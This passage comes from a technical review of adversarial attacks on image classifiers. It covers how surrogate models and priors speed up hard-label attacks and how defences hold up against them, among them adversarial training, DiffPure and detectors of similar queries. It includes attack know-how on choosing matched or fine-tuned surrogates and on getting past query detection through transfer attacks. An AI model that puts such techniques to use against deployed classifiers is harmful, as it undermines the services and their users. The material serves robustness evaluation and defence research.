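Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recording, at each step, the true prior accuracy and whether each surrogate's ray reached the target class. They could also remove the priors halfway through an attack. If progress then returned to Sign-OPT's normal rate, the priors or their weights would be the cause. If the attack remained slow, it had probably reached a bad part of the boundary.

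### How far the results generalise

All the targeted results for these methods come from one research group. The four researchers who wrote the Prior-OPT paper also worked on PARS-OPT. The group has published its code, so others can check the results, and it reports results unfavourable to its own priors, including the better performance of ARS-OPT-S. But settings that happened to favour or handicap one method could affect both papers.

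The attacked models and surrogates in the targeted tests all recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their training images overlap heavily. An attacker who had to build a surrogate from other data would probably get less accurate priors. CLIP is the main exception to this overlap, but there are no targeted tests on it, so we cannot tell how much of the untargeted gain would remain in a targeted attack.

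The choice of target class also limits the results. Neighbouring classes are often related, and surrogates might give worse directions towards a less similar target. The tests use only one starting photograph for each target class, so they compare the methods fairly but cannot show whether the value of a prior depends on the photograph. For example, a surrogate that mislabels the starting photograph may need a substitute class from the first step.

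The main tables give no error bars or results from repeated runs, although the methods draw new random directions at every step. The large early gains are too consistent across models to be chance, but small differences in mean distortion are harder to interpret. On GC ViT, Prior-OPT finished with a slightly lower mean distortion than Sign-OPT but slightly fewer successes, so which method ranks higher depends on the measure. All the models attacked in these targeted tests were undefended.

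## Do defences make surrogate information less useful?

Some defences change the attacked model's boundary, so an ordinary surrogate no longer approximates it well and the attacker needs one whose boundary has changed in a similar way. Others only restrict what an attacker can learn from queries, and the attacker can partly make up for this by relying more on a surrogate.

### How adversarial training changes the boundary

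Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, which Awad and colleagues call the most reliable defence, looks for parameters w that solve

min_w E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; w) ],

where L is the loss, E is the average over training images x with labels y, and δ is a change of at most ε to each number in the image. Training alternates between two steps. An attack alters each batch of images to raise the loss, and an update then changes the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Where this succeeds, the model gives the same label to every point within ε of a training image, so the boundary has moved outwards wherever it used to come closer than that.

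Adversarial training removes the parts of the boundary nearest to an image, which are the same parts that an ordinary surrogate describes. Distances measured on the surrogate are therefore too short, and its gradients may point towards a boundary that the defended model no longer has. This may explain why starting images made on ordinary surrogates usually saved Suya, Chi and colleagues few queries against adversarially trained models.

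A photograph of the target class loses less of its value as a starting image. But adversarially trained models misclassify more unaltered images, so the attacker may have to try several photographs.

### Hard-label attacks with matched surrogates

Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT on models with adversarial training and on models with a variant called TRADES. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

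L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. The penalty grows when a small change to the image changes those probabilities, and β controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

The surrogates in these tests were also adversarially trained, and on ImageNet they were all ResNet-50s, like the attacked models. One surrogate was trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 in each pixel value, depending on the test, and another to withstand changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3. Prior-OPT did better than the other attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 when it used two such surrogates together.

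Xu and colleagues tested PARS-OPT on an adversarially trained model and on one defended by MIMIR. They describe MIMIR as the state of the art on RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models. MIMIR first trains a vision transformer to reconstruct clean images from altered images with parts missing. The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so it was probably similar to the MIMIR model in having trained on altered images, but not in its architecture. The team's methods again did best, ahead of Prior-OPT with the same surrogate.

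All of these tests were untargeted. They show that priors can still help against a defended model when the surrogate has a similar defence. The attacks used only adversarially trained surrogates, so the tests do not measure how much an ordinary surrogate would have helped.

A defended model could also be fooled on most images in these tests and still resist every change it was trained to withstand. The ImageNet tests count an attack as successful if the change has a Euclidean length of up to 12.3, about four times the length of 3 that one of the surrogates was trained to resist. The mean distortion needed to fool a defended model is therefore more informative than the success rate.

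### Targeted attacks without queries

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes targeted attacks on defended models, but all of them are transfer-only. It covers adversarial training and four defences that process the image before or during classification. The table shows how L2T, the benchmark's strongest targeted attack on undefended models, performed with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

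| Defence | How it works | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT) | | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on altered images | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| HGD | Uses a denoising network to clean the image | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | Labels many noisy copies and takes a vote | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| NRP | Uses a purifying network to remove the change | 80.2% | 2.7% |
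| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model | 42.1% | 2.9% |

HGD gave almost no protection. It trains the denoiser but leaves the classifier behind it unchanged, so a surrogate can still approximate the classifier's boundary well. If the denoiser misses the features that L2T added, those features reach a classifier with no defence of its own.

The other four defences nearly eliminated targeted success, but untargeted success rates were much higher. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark counts an untargeted attack as successful whenever the label is wrong, even if the defended model would have mislabelled the unaltered image. Very weak attacks scored about 40% against adversarial training and 26% against randomised smoothing, so L2T probably added only about 9 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

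That explanation doesn't work for NRP, against which some attacks scored as low as 15%. L2T usually pushed the image out of its true class despite NRP, but the purified image was seldom classified as the target. Untargeted results on a defended model can therefore be a very poor guide to targeted ones, which is a reason not to extend the Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT results to targeted attacks.

Of the 25 targeted attacks in the benchmark, 24 succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained model. The exception is OPS, which combines transformations of the image with random changes to it and has a listed success rate of 45.2%. This figure needs checking because it is more than twice the 19.7% listed for OPS on an undefended VGG-16, and because Wang and colleagues conclude that all the attacks in that comparison had limited effect on the defences.

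Targeted success might be higher with a surrogate that was adversarially trained like the target model. Most of the attacks with these low rates used an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, and Awad and colleagues found in untargeted tests that adversarially trained surrogates transferred far better to adversarially trained models. We cannot estimate the gain in targeted success from those untargeted results.

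### Hiding scores and giving unreliable answers

A company can hide its classifier's scores and return only the top label. One query then gives the sign of a slope but not its size. According to the formulas for Sign-OPT, the attacker needs about π/2 (1.57) times as many random directions to estimate a gradient as accurately as with exact slopes. The attacker also needs a starting image and more queries for binary searches.

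None of this prevents an attack, as the targeted results on undefended models show. Xu and colleagues argue that hard-label attacks expose the weakness of "security-through-obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection. Hiding scores has no effect on the surrogate, so a good surrogate becomes more useful as the attacked model returns less information.

Defences that use randomness interfere with queries in another way. Under DiffPure, for example, an image near the boundary may get different labels on different queries. Suppose each sign in a gradient estimate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The squared cosine from the random directions is then multiplied by about (2p − 1)². If 75% of the signs are correct, it falls to a quarter of its original value, and the attacker needs about four times as many queries to compensate.

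The surrogate's gradient has no such noise, but the attacker still needs the attacked model's outputs to decide how much weight to give that gradient. Prior-OPT's slope measurements could become very inaccurate, because one wrong output early in a binary search can send the search to the wrong interval.

### Detecting similar queries

Hard-label attacks send many images that are almost identical. At each step, Sign-OPT tests about 200 slightly tilted rays at the same distance from the original. The images in a binary search become even more alike. Ma and colleagues stop their searches at an interval of 0.0001. The last images therefore differ by less than one brightness level in a single colour channel of a single pixel (0.0039 on the same scale).

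A detector can look for this pattern by storing a compact fingerprint of each incoming image, designed so that similar images have similar fingerprints, and comparing each new query with earlier ones. If a user sends too many close matches, the service can block the user or ask for further checks. The threshold must balance catching attackers against flagging honest users, who also send similar images, such as frames from a video or several photographs of the same object. Adaptive attackers have made some published detectors of this kind less effective.

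A better prior lets the attack reach a given distortion with fewer queries, which leaves a detector fewer to examine. But this might not help against a strict detector, since a single gradient estimate includes about 200 similar images with or without a prior. To stay below a low threshold, an attacker would have to replace most of the random directions with surrogate gradients, and the attacks that used only surrogate gradients soon stalled even on an undefended model.

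Query detection works by finding queries that resemble earlier ones, so it cannot catch a transfer-only attack, in which the attacker sends only one finished image. The proxy-class method of Inkawhich and colleagues would also be hard to detect, because its preparatory queries are ordinary photographs of different things.

Detection therefore makes most sense alongside a defence that changes the decision boundary. If the detector stops long searches, the attacker has to rely on transfer, and L2T's targeted images almost never transferred to the adversarially trained model. An attacker with a well-matched surrogate might do better.

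### Choosing surrogates for a robustness test

Weak surrogates produce weak attacks, so a developer who tests a defence with them can easily overestimate the model's robustness. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how large this error can be. The table compares two untargeted attacks with the same ResNet-50 surrogate and distortion limit. One applies a standard momentum method to the ordinary network. The other, DRA, first fine-tunes the network so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images in each class.

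| Defence | Success with the ordinary ResNet-50 | Success with the DRA ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 70.8% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 93.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 85.7% |
| NRP | 58.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 75.3% |

DiffPure appears to stop almost seven in eight attacks that use the ordinary surrogate, but it stops only one in four that use the fine-tuned one. Both surrogates have the same architecture, so a tester who reports only "a ResNet-50 surrogate" omits the most important detail, which is whether the surrogate was fine-tuned.

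Awad and colleagues also attacked their own models with full access, which provides another check. They had trained the models to withstand changes of up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Under direct PGD attacks with changes of up to 5, none of the 36 models labelled more than 13% of images correctly. Yet in the transfer tests, eight of these models averaged 48% accuracy against images made on ordinary surrogates with changes of up to 16. Someone who ran only that transfer test might conclude that the models could withstand changes eight times as large as those in their training. When the images were made on adversarially trained surrogates, average accuracy fell to 13%, much closer to the direct attack result.

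Developers can attack their own model directly, so they should not rely on transfer tests alone. But a direct attack can mislead if the defence hides or distorts the model's gradients. Awad and colleagues note that early defences of this kind gave a false sense of security, and that adaptive attacks later broke them. Surrogates are useful here because their gradients do not pass through the defence. If images made on a surrogate fool a model that resists direct attack, the defence is probably obscuring the model's gradients without removing the weakness.

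Tests can also overstate the danger. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test altered images at full numerical precision, although an attacker usually has to save them as ordinary image files. They recommend saving the images before testing them. This could matter for hard-label attacks too, because rounding an image to 256 brightness levels shifts it by roughly 0.001 along any given direction, about ten times the interval at which Ma and colleagues stop their binary searches.

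Awad and colleagues also want developers to measure how well attacks built using a robust model transfer to other models. A company that publishes its adversarially trained model gives attackers a matched surrogate for other companies' defended models and for any private version of its own model.
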